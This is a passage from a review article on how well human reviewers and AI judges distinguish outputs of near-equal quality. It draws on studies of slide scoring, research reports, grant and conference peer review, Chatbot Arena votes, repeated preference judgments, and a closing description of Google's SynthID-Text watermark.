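| 2 to 5 points | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 points | 70.2% | 75.7% |
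| 10 points or more | 87.0% | 90.9% |

Averaging three scorings instead of using one raised agreement from 70% to over 75% for gaps of 5 to 10 points. The human choices were the same in both columns, so the apparent threshold fell because the scores became less noisy. GPT-5.4's scores for the same slide typically varied by 3 to 4 points between scorings, more than the gap in the smallest group.

The groups in the column with the 46.7% figure add up to all 2,990 comparisons in which people picked a winner, so the smallest group seems to include pairs with equal scores. Those pairs can't match either choice, so the figure does not mean that people tended to prefer the lower-scoring slide. The last column leaves out 39 pairs with equal scores.

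Overall, GPT-5.4's scores matched people's picks 72% of the time, while two people who judged the same pair agreed only 59% of the time. These rates may not be comparable, because the 72% leaves out ties and the 59% may count a tie and a win as a disagreement. With ties included, GPT-5.4 and people agreed only 51% to 53% of the time. The 59% also comes from only 154 pairs. Given the agreement rates in the middle column of the table, two people should agree at least 64% of the time when both pick a winner.

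Some of the disagreement came from different criteria rather than noise, so it could have persisted even if people had seen every difference perfectly. People tended to reward slides that looked right, while GPT-5.4's instructions also gave substantial weight to editability. One method of making slides drew arrows as loose shapes that did not stay attached when someone moved a box. For two AI models, people preferred the slides made this way, but GPT-5.4 gave them lower average scores.

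The slides also show that appearance can be a poor guide to quality. One reconstructed figure had nearly all the right boxes, labels and colours, but almost every arrow pointed the wrong way, so the slide showed the original process in reverse. A researcher glancing at it might well approve it. GPT-5.4 gave it 22 out of 25 for editability but only 10 out of 30 for structure.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied much longer outputs. Five experts ranked AI-written reports that answered research questions, and took 45 to 50 minutes to compare three reports. The researchers compared the experts' rankings with scores from another AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then recalculated agreement for smaller groups of systems, chosen using the experts' overall ranking.

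| Systems included | Agreement between two experts | Agreement between experts and AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Top two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Top three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| First, third and last | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| First and last | 73.1% | 83.7% |

Agreement rose when the researchers removed systems of similar quality. Experts could declare ties, and the researchers counted a tie and a win as a disagreement, so the 55% agreement for the top two systems is not as close to guessing as it looks. Under a more lenient rule for ties, agreement across all six systems rose to 82.9%, so two experts picked opposite winners in no more than about 17% of comparisons. More often, they disagreed because one declared a tie and the other picked a winner.

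The table is weaker evidence for a threshold than it looks. The researchers used the experts' rankings both to choose the systems and to measure agreement, which tends to exaggerate the contrast. Each pair of systems also had only about 40 comparisons on average, so the difference between 55% and 73% has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The top two systems were versions of the same tool, while the first- and last-ranked systems had different designs and purposes, so the pairs differed in how similar their features were as well as in quality.

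Experts also wanted different things from a report. One expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims. The AI judge and the experts disagreed most consistently about one system, Elicit, which the judge placed second and the experts placed fifth. Without Elicit, agreement between the experts and the AI judge rose from 51.6% to 58.9%, but agreement between experts rose only from 55% to 57%. The researchers had reformatted all the reports to look alike, which they suspect made Elicit's harder to read.

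### Similarity between summaries

Instead of scoring quality, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, measured how easy it is to tell two AI models' outputs apart. They had each model summarise the same text five times and used software to measure the similarity between summaries. Their measure, called separability, is

δ = max(S_AA, S_BB) − S_AB

where S_AA is the average similarity among model A's own summaries, S_BB is the same for model B, and S_AB is the average similarity between one model's summaries and the other's. If S_AA is 0.8, S_BB is 0.6 and S_AB is 0.5, separability is 0.3. It is low when all the summaries resemble each other, and also when each model's summaries vary so much that neither has a recognisable style.

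Thirty people took part. For each text, a participant compared five different pairs of summaries, with one from each model in every pair, and could say they had no preference. The researchers called the answers inconsistent if the participant preferred model A's summary in one pair and model B's in another. Most sets of answers were inconsistent when separability was 0.2 or lower, but fewer than half were inconsistent when it was around 0.4.

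On 100 news articles, participants picked the same model in all five pairs 46% of the time. Someone who guessed every time would do so only about 6% of the time. The 46% rate is about what we would expect if a participant had an 86% chance of picking the same model in each pair.

Inconsistent answers also don't prove that people failed to notice differences. Model A may have written the better summary in one pair and model B in the next, so even a perfect reader would have switched from A to B. To measure how reliably people judge a given pair, researchers would have to show them the same pair more than once.

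Like DreamSim's distances between images, separability measures feature similarity, not the quality gap. Participants were more consistent when comparing GPT-3.5 with FLAN-T5, which differ in design and abilities, than when comparing models trained in similar ways, even at lower levels of separability. This suggests that both quality and similarity affected their choices. Ghosh and colleagues proposed giving less weight to votes on outputs with low separability when ranking models. That would reduce the influence of guesses, but also of well-founded votes between near-copies.

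### Losses from compressing a model

Developers often compress AI models by storing their numbers less precisely, a process called quantization, which makes the models cheaper to run. A compressed model usually gives similar answers to the original, so having people compare their answers tests whether they notice a small loss of quality.

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) compares a large model that originally stored each number in 16 bits with a 4-bit version. On the harder of two sets of prompts, human evaluators reported a drop of 16.6% in French and 16.0% in Japanese for the 4-bit version, but automatic tests showed an average drop of only 1.7% in Japanese.

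These percentages measure different things. The human figure is the fall in the compressed model's win rate relative to 50%, so a drop of 16.0% means the compressed model won 42% of comparisons with the original. The preference margin is only 0.08, which is a near-tie. A small but fairly consistent loss of quality could produce both this win rate and a small fall in test scores, so the figures alone don't show that people noticed something the automatic tests missed.

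Milder compression, with 8-bit storage, gave mixed results. On the harder prompts, the compressed model's win rate was 44% in Korean but about 54% in Japanese, and on the other set of prompts it reached 56% in Japanese. Compression is unlikely to have made the model better at Japanese, so variation of several points in either direction probably reflects noise or incidental changes in style. The 4-bit results are more convincing because the compressed model lost on the harder prompts in all five languages tested.

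An older test of translation systems found no clear loss from milder compression. In *Pieces of Eight* (2018), native speakers scored 100 sentences per system from 0 to 5. The average scores for the 8-bit and 32-bit versions of each system differed by at most about 0.1 points, and neither version consistently scored higher. Only one person scored each language, so the test could easily have missed a small loss.

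The translations could also differ in wording even when their averages were equal. In one example, heavy rain might cause "more severe damage" than the wind in the 32-bit version and "heavier damage" in the 8-bit version. Any reader who saw both would notice the difference, but few would have a strong reason to prefer one.

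## Repeated expert review of similar proposals and plans

Nobody can measure how different two project plans are the way software measures blur, and a plan's results may take years to arrive. The closest evidence comes from giving the same proposals to separate experts and checking whether they agree. Funders and scientific conferences already do something similar when they ask several reviewers to judge each application or paper.

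Experts may disagree because the proposals are too close in quality for anyone to rank reliably, or because the experts want different things from a proposal. Organisers have often removed the weak proposals beforehand, so the remaining ones are closer in quality than proposals in general.

### Reviews of 25 funded grant applications

Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, describes an experiment in which Elizabeth Pier and colleagues gave 43 experienced reviewers 25 real applications for biomedical research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH had eventually funded all 25, some immediately and others after revision. On average, two scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications.

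Each reviewer was consistent in turning strengths and weaknesses into a score, but reviewers differed in how much a weakness lowered the score. This difference matters less when one person chooses between two plans, because they apply the same standard to both. But the reviewers also disagreed in their written critiques, so different scoring habits can't fully explain why their scores differed.

In the same project, reviewers also met in four panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured the reviewers' agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when reviewers agree no more than they would by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. Each panel had moved towards a shared view that the other panels didn't hold. So if a clinic's managers discuss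 two plans until they agree on one, their agreement is weak evidence that another group would have picked the same plan.

The NIH's original decisions suggest that the applications it funded straight away were better. But those decisions came from the same kind of review, so they can't establish that Pier's reviewers missed a real difference in quality.

### Restriction of range

Removing weak proposals lowers agreement even if reviewers judge exactly as well as before. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. It affects *reliability*, a common measure of agreement, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals:

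reliability = q² / (q² + e²)

A proposal's quality is the average score that all suitable reviewers would give it, and q is the standard deviation of quality across the proposals. A reviewer's error is the difference between their score and that average, and e is the standard deviation of one reviewer's errors. Suppose that e is 1 point and that quality and errors both follow normal distributions. The table compares a full pool of proposals with a pool of only strong ones.

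| Pool | q | Reliability | One reviewer ranks two proposals correctly | Two reviewers agree on the ranking | Reviewers needed for a reliability of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 0.75 | 0.36 | 70% | 62% | 6 |
| Strong proposals only | 0.25 | 0.06 | 58% | 52% | 48 |

The reviewers are equally accurate in both rows, with a JND of about 0.95 points, but the average gap between two proposals is 0.85 points in the full pool and only 0.28 points among the strong ones. A researcher who saw only the second row might wrongly conclude that the reviewers were very inaccurate.

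In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee found this pattern in real scores. Three reviewers had judged each of 72 biomedical applications, and the reliability of one reviewer's score was about 0.37 across the whole set. When the researchers kept only the best applications, the estimate fell, sometimes to exactly zero. The fall is probably exaggerated because they used the same scores to pick the best applications and to measure agreement. Still, the finding makes Pier's result much less surprising. Pier's team had cautioned that its findings might not apply to a full range of applications.

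Erosheva and colleagues add that reviewers normally score each application against everything a funder might receive. We can't tell from their scores how well they would rank only the best few. A person choosing between two AI-written plans faces that narrower task.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders. It estimates the reliability of a single review at 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Under the assumptions behind the table, a reviewer would rank two randomly chosen applications correctly 64% to 68% of the time.

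The Foundation Dam, one of the funders, had both the lowest reliability and the smallest disagreements. Its reviewers differed from an application's average score by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.00 at another funder, the Kavli Trust. But Dam's scores also varied least overall, so even small disagreements were enough to change the ranking of applications. Reviewers who give two plans nearly the same score may therefore agree closely on their quality without knowing which is better.

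Data from other funders can also seem contradictory. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* sorted 50,727 European research proposals by how close their three reviewers' scores were. Proposals averaged 85.1 points when all three scores were within 10 points of each other, and 70.3 when every pair of scores differed by more than 10. By that measure, reviewers agreed more about good proposals. But *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications and only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. That study counted an application as fundable if it scored below 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Two reviewers could therefore give a weak application a 3 and a 5 and still agree, while scores of 1.8 and 2.1 for a strong one counted as a disagreement.

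Hesselberg and colleagues also found that stable differences between reviewers, such as a habit of scoring harshly, explained only 3.1% of the variance in disagreement. Specialists disagreed slightly more than other reviewers. Over half of the variance came from particular combinations of reviewer and application. This share includes both lasting differences in what reviewers value and variation that would appear if the same person read the same application on another day. Separating the two would require repeat reviews by the same person.

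### Two committees for the same conference papers

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees, which didn't know about the duplication. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on 23.0% of 882 papers. If both had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%.

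The organisers had not removed the weak papers first, so the full set varied widely in quality. Beygelzimer and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective. The last column of the table shows the rate for committees that accept papers at random.

| Papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | Same rate with random acceptance |
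|---|---|---|
| Top 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| Top 22.7% (actual rate) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Top 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Top 3.1% (featured talks only) | 88.8% | 96.9% |

For the featured talks, one committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. This is what you would expect if the best papers were hard to tell apart. But the organisers also considered how many people a talk would interest, so the committees may have disagreed partly about how widely the talks would appeal.

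The conference had run a similar test in 2014, which *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) revisits. The committees disagreed on 25.9% of 166 papers in that test, so the process had not become noticeably less consistent as the conference grew.

After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed committee members the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, members called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. A borderline paper is in effect nearly tied with the papers just across the acceptance threshold. Members stood by their own committee's decision in 45% of the responses and thought the other committee was right in 7%. The responses covered only 99 of the 203 disputed papers.

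Some splits arose because one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Near-equal quality can't explain those cases, because the committee that accepted the paper didn't know about the flaw.

In a parallel survey, even co-authors, who know their papers well, disagreed roughly a third of the time about which of their joint submissions was better. That rate would result if each had a 79% chance of ranking any two papers correctly, but it could also result if they valued different kinds of contribution.

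### Professional work and research reports by AI

In *BankerToolBench* (2026), bankers compared two AI systems' work on the same investment banking task without knowing which system had produced which. Their preferences very closely matched scores from a detailed marking scheme for GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, whose scores were usually far apart. The match was weaker for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores were closer, as the agreement curves for text would predict.

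Different criteria also contributed. For the closer pair of systems, the scores matched the bankers' judgments of accuracy much better than their judgments of formatting.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) provides a larger sample of AI-written research reports. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.50 for law and regulation but only 0.35 for the arts. The experts' tastes may have varied more in the arts, or the arts reports may have been closer in quality.

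An AI judge trained on these votes could agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other. If every expert had the same chance of picking the better report in every pair, the judge's upper limit would be about 83%, rather than the 71.4% that the paper treats as the practical limit.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Checking whether experts picked the better plan requires comparing their judgments with later results, because experts can agree and still be wrong. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports a weak link between reviewers' scores and what funded projects later produced. But restriction of range also affects this comparison, because unfunded applications produce no results to compare.

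Two linked experiments on research ideas largely avoid that problem. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) collected 49 ideas from AI researchers and two sets of 49 from an AI system, one that the system ranked highest and one that a researcher picked from its output. They used software to give all the ideas the same writing style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing their source.

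The ideas that the system ranked highest scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. Their overall scores were closer, at 4.85 and 4.68. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random review of one of these AI ideas would score it higher than a random review of a human idea 62% of the time on novelty, but only 53% of the time overall.

The experts also agreed little about individual ideas. The researchers split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and tested whether the other half's scores could tell them apart. Accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same test gave 66.0% for the NeurIPS papers and 71.9% for papers at another AI conference. For the ideas, each half contained only one or two reviewers, and there were no experimental results to judge. The ideas may also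 have been fairly similar in quality, since the human authors rated theirs as about average for them and the AI ideas were chosen as the best of a much larger number.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out one idea each, which took about 100 hours on average. The researchers chose a topic but not the idea, so poorly rated ideas were tried too. New experts reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

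| Overall score | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| 24 AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| 19 human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher before the work. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Scores for the AI ideas fell more than those for the human ideas, and this difference was statistically significant, so the first reviewers had probably overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones.

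Within each group, the earlier scores barely predicted the later ones. The correlation for overall scores was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ideas. With so few projects, a true correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with both results. Noise in the reviews also lowers the measured correlation. If both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect link between an idea's promise and its success would appear as a correlation of 0.5. The later scores are also expert opinions, although they were based on experiments that had been run.

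Some weaknesses became clear only when someone carried out the idea. One AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Another excited a reviewer because it included tests with native speakers of different languages, but the person carrying it out used automatic scoring instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. In the first experiment, the experts' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with how exciting they found an idea and at only 0.10 with how feasible they thought it was. Someone who has to carry out the plan they choose would probably give feasibility more weight.

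## Votes and ratings on the outputs of AI models

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so the largest collections of choices between AI outputs come from ordinary users. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a request, reads two AI models' answers side by side without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.8 million of these votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. With that many votes, researchers can detect very small average preferences between models, but they can learn much less about whether any one voter could tell which answer was better, because almost every pair of answers gets only one vote.

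### How common near-ties are

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, counted the near-ties in three sets of votes on chat answers, images and computer code. The counts exclude ties, and a near-tie here is a preference margin of 0.10 or less (a split of 60–40 or closer).

| Votes on | Comparisons | Minimum votes for each | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | 34 pairs of models | 200 | 6 (17.6%) |
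| Images | 5,016 pairs of models, each on a single prompt | 10 | 710 (14.2%) |
| Code | 66 pairs of models | 10 | 27 (41%) |

The three percentages are hard to compare because ten votes are too few to estimate the true margin well. If the better option wins 75% of votes in the long run, ten votes will still split 6–4 or closer about 22% of the time. If the two options are equally popular, ten votes will split more unevenly than 6–4 about 34% of the time. The figures for images and code therefore mix real near-ties with pairs that split closely by chance. The margins for chat answers are more reliable, but they cover only 34 pairs, so the true share of near-ties among such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 34%. Lee also thinks that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. If so, near-ties may be more common among the pairs that this count leaves out.

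When comparing code, voters could run the programs before choosing, but seeing whether a program worked evidently didn't settle which one they preferred. Lee suggests that they also care about readability, efficiency and the look of the interface.

### The number of votes a small margin requires

Lee gives a simple rule for how many votes a researcher needs to detect a preference:

n = 2.63 / margin²

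The rule follows from the random error in a vote share. When two options are equally popular, the share of n votes that goes to one of them varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. At the usual 5% level, a result is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. For 90% of samples to pass that mark, the true margin must be another 1.28 standard deviations larger, for a total of 3.24 × 0.5/√n, which rearranges to Lee's rule.

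For example, if people pick one model's answers 56% of the time, the margin is 0.06 and the researcher needs about 731 votes (2.63/0.0036). Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed.

| True share for the better option | Votes needed for a 90% chance of detecting the preference | Chance of detecting it with 200 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 26,300 | 6% |
| 55% | 1,052 | 29% |
| 56% | 731 | 40% |
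| 60% | 263 | 81% |
| 75% | 42 | Over 99.9% |

A researcher who collects 200 votes will miss a true 56–44 preference 60% of the time. The researcher can then accurately report that people showed no significant preference, but can't conclude that the models are equally good. Even if the 200 votes split 100–100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 57%. To show that two models are close, the researcher has to decide how small a margin is negligible and collect enough votes to rule out anything larger. Ruling out a true share more than 2 percentage points from 50% takes about 2,400 votes, even if they split evenly.

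Lee recommends first estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. The 56% in the worked example comes from a pilot of 50 votes, which is too few to plan with. A result of 28 votes out of 50 is compatible with a true share between 42% and 70%, so the researcher might need fewer than 70 votes or many thousands. The researcher also doesn't yet know which model people prefer.

The rule also counts only votes for one answer over the other. In the votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed, voters chose a tie 18.7% of the time and rated both answers as bad 17.0% of the time. At those rates, a researcher has to collect about 1,140 votes to get 731 that count.

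### What a tie vote means

In the models of ties described earlier, a tie is a sign that the voter perceived little or no difference in quality. Lee's data fit this reading, with a median tie rate of 11.4% across the 34 pairs of chat models and 21.1% among the near-ties.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in three other sets of Arena votes. How often voters declared a tie had almost no connection to how close the two models' overall ratings were, except that ties were slightly rarer between the most unequal models. The question mattered more. Ties were 37% more likely on the questions that GPT-4.1 rated as easiest, and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. If two models both answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, a tie shows that the question was easy but provides little evidence about which model is better.

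The two findings can both be right, because Lee measured closeness from the votes on each pair, while Tang and colleagues used ratings that combine a model's results against many opponents. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in Tang and colleagues' data were ties. That rate is so high that it probably includes votes for "both are bad", which may not depend on how close the answers were.

Most rating systems move two models' ratings closer together after a tie. When Tang and colleagues left the ratings unchanged after ties, the ratings became up to 3% better, in relative terms, at predicting later votes, including ties. The improvement is small, but it suggests that a tie is weaker evidence of equal ability than the usual update implies.

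### Even splits between plainly different answers

Two models can split the vote evenly even if every voter has a clear favourite. Suppose one model wins 80% of votes on programming questions and loses 80% of votes on letter-writing requests. If voters ask for both equally often, the total is 50–50.

Chatbot Arena's votes can't show how often this happens, because for any pair of models, over 99.9% of prompts had received only one vote. A single vote depends on the two answers, the voter's taste and chance. Lee found that the outcome varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, a test with a fixed set of questions, but some of the variation Lee attributes to prompts must come from the voters.

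*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example of clear preferences adding up to a nearly even total. In its experiment, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. An AI model had written one answer with access to notes about the person and the other without them. The researchers used another AI model to select pairs that differed substantially. When the answering model had ordinary instructions about using the notes, people preferred the answer written with notes 38.7% of the time and the answer written without them 41.9% of the time, and called the rest about the same.

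The result depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. For answers from Claude Opus 5, people preferred the version with notes by 48.1% to 36.5%, and for those from GPT-5.2, by 44.1% to 34.9%. For answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, they preferred the version without notes by 59.5% to 30.7%. There were probably only about 90 judgments for each model, so the first two leads could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead as large as the third. A developer who looked only at the total might conclude that the notes made no difference to users.

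Answers can also look quite different while making similar points. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate 90 pairs of answers from 1 to 5 for similarity of meaning and of form. One pair scored 0.85 on embedding similarity, a common software measure that compares numerical summaries of two texts, but people gave it 3 for meaning and 1 for form. Across all pairs, embedding similarity correlated moderately with people's ratings of meaning (0.42) but not significantly with their ratings of form (0.14). The ratings of form mostly reflected lists, length and headings.

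The researchers had edited some pairs to vary their form, so the sample can't show how common such differences are. But they also compared answers from 18 models and found that each model had its own way of using headings and of opening and closing an answer. A voter may see at once that only one answer has headings and bullet points but still not know which answer is better.

### Three sources of an even split

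When many people judge the same pair of answers, the votes may split evenly for different reasons. People may see no difference and guess. They may see the difference and disagree, with half always preferring the first answer and half always preferring the second. Or each person's preference may change from one occasion to the next. The vote count is identical in all three cases, but other data can distinguish them.

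| Source of the split | "Are these the same or different?" | Stated strength of preference | The same person's second pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees a difference | Same | Mostly ties and weak preferences | Matches the first about half the time |
| People disagree | Different | Can be strong on both sides | Nearly always matches the first |
| Each person wavers | Different | Weak, or strong but changeable | Matches the first about half the time |

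Repeated picks can be turned into a measure of disagreement. Let p be one person's chance of picking the first answer, and suppose that p averages one half across people, with variance v. Two different people then agree half the time, but one person makes the same pick twice with probability

1/2 + 2v

Let v be the variance, across people, in the chance of picking answer A over answer B. If everyone guesses or wavers evenly between the two, v is 0 and people repeat their picks 50% of the time. If half the people have a 90% chance of picking A and the other half have a 10% chance, v is 0.16 and people repeat their picks 82% of the time. The researcher should swap the order of the answers the second time, so that a habit of picking one side isn't mistaken for a stable preference.

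The largest set of votes in which many people judged the same pairs comes from Infinity-Chat, a collection of real chatbot requests that have no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) chose 50 of the requests and ten pairs of answers to each, and had 25 people judge every pair. People could express a strong or weak preference, and they often disagreed. For some pairs, the judgments were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

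Strong preferences in both directions are good evidence that people saw a difference, but showing whether the disagreement would last requires asking the same people again. By Lee's rule, twenty-five votes are enough to reliably detect a preference only if the split is about 82–18 or wider, so people may favour one answer by 60–40 even when the votes look evenly split.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 separate ratings of each of 750 answers, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two answers often had similar average ratings even though people disagreed about which was better. AI judges and reward models matched people's scores less well when the comparison included only answers of similar quality. The researchers conclude that these systems handle such answers poorly. But part of the drop must come from restriction of range, which also lowered the agreement between reviewers of the best grant applications.

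The 90 pairs that Qiu and colleagues studied came from the same 500, so combining the two datasets would show how often people split evenly on pairs that other people had rated as very different.

### Repeated choices after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test of whether people make the same choices twice. Ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices.

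| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The rate for "slightly better" looks close to 50%, but guessing would produce a lower rate because participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as not repeating the choice. People gave that answer 18% of the time in the main experiment, and someone who did so at random and otherwise guessed would repeat a choice only 41% of the time. With 29 judgments, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 74%, so the data neither establish that weak preferences are guesses nor rule it out.

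The gap between weak and strong preferences is in the expected direction, but with so few judgments it could be due to chance. If we ignore ties and assume that a person has the same chance of picking the favoured answer on both occasions, the rates imply a chance of about 71% for "slightly better" and 85% for "much better". In Thurstone's model, those correspond to gaps of about 0.8 and 1.5 JNDs. These rough figures suggest that even someone who calls an answer *much* better might pick the other one later.

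Some participants may have changed their minds because what they wanted had changed, as in the experiments with snacks. Participants who remembered an earlier choice may also have repeated it to be consistent, which would have reduced the number of changes.

The researchers tested their reward model on only the 291 "much better" judgments, and it predicted 72.8% of them correctly. Keeping only these judgments is a reasonable way to remove noisy labels, but it also removes most of the information about close comparisons. The 72.8% is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would do on two answers that a person finds nearly equal.

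### Grouping answers by equal quality

Another way to study close answers is to let people say that they are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead used AI scores to find pairs of equally good answers, so they could test whether AI judges favour their own writing. Two AI models scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers counted two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, both answers advised cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

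To check the 0.25-point rule, three experts sorted 1,000 answers, ten for each question, into groups of equal quality. Yang and colleagues avoided forced choice because it makes people name a winner even when the difference is negligible, which adds noise to the close comparisons they wanted to measure precisely. The experts agreed fairly well, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their groups matched the rule for 79.8% of pairs, even though the researchers had deliberately selected answers with close scores.

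That match is hard to interpret without knowing how often each method called a pair equal. If both did so for 30% of pairs, for example, they would agree 58% of the time by chance. The 0.25-point threshold is also just the smallest step on the scoring scale, not a measured limit of what people notice. The two AI judges' scores for the *same* answer differed by 0.54 points on average, so a 0.25-point difference between two answers could easily be due to chance.

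Grouping also can't represent the chains of indifference that Luce described, because two answers grouped with the same third answer must also be grouped with each other. The expert has to draw a boundary somewhere, and two nearly identical answers may end up on opposite sides.

A researcher who wants to know whether a small gap affects people's picks should therefore use forced choice. If Peirce and Jastrow had called the weights equal whenever they felt no confidence, they would never have found that their guesses beat chance. Grouping is more useful for finding answers that experts are content to treat as interchangeable.

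### Labels that may express no preference

All of these methods assume that people have an opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels reflect no opinion. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people asked about the same political issue months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many respondents seem to have had no view and answered to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant.

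In a set of chatbot answers rated from 0 to 100, one person rated the same exchange three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. Such different scores are unlikely to reflect an actual opinion about the greeting.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange twice with scores at least 15 points apart. They divided the cases into four types:

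- **Non-attitudes (25 cases):** the person had no preference to report, as with the greeting.
- **Constructed preferences (14 cases):** the person formed an opinion on the spot and might form another one next time. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
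- **Measurement artifacts (4 cases):** the person probably misread the task or the answer.
- **Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case):** the person had a real opinion that had not yet become firm.

The 57% figure covers only ratings that were already inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that 57% of all labels are empty. In the same data, individual raters gave scores at least 15 points apart to about 20% of repeated or nearly identical exchanges. The researchers also used their own judgment to decide whether an exchange gave people any reason to have a preference. Someone who rated the greeting 10 may have been careless, though Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

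A stronger objection is that existing models of choice can already handle unstable answers. If someone picks draft A in 75% of situations, Thurstone's model represents this as a modest preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but they say such models can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from one that depends on something irrelevant, such as wording.

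Their evidence also consists of ratings of single answers, which may be less stable than choices between two. On Chatbot Arena, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that for pairs of models whose versions never changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and it rose among returning voters too. Yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024. People had raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing which models they preferred on the whole. Similarly, someone who rates a greeting 10 one day and 100 another might still choose consistently between two greetings. But the stronger model's share is an average, which can stay flat if individuals change their minds in opposite directions, so it doesn't show that each person's choices are stable.

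Removing inconsistent raters also shifts the overall judgment. In a second dataset, on how harmful various requests were, the more consistent half of the raters scored the requests about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. A developer who dropped them to reduce noise would also make the system stricter.

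### The SynthID-Text watermark trial

Google tested a change to its chatbot's answers that users were not meant to notice. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a hidden statistical mark that lets software recognise text from a particular AI model. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, at random from a list of likely candidates. SynthID-Text draws several candidates and runs a knockout tournament between them, using scores that depend on a secret key and the preceding words. The winners tend to have high scores, which software with the key can detect later. In the version that Google tested, each candidate's chance of being chosen, averaged over all possible random scores, is the same as it would be without the watermark. The watermark can change the wording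 of a particular answer, but the answers should be just as good on average.

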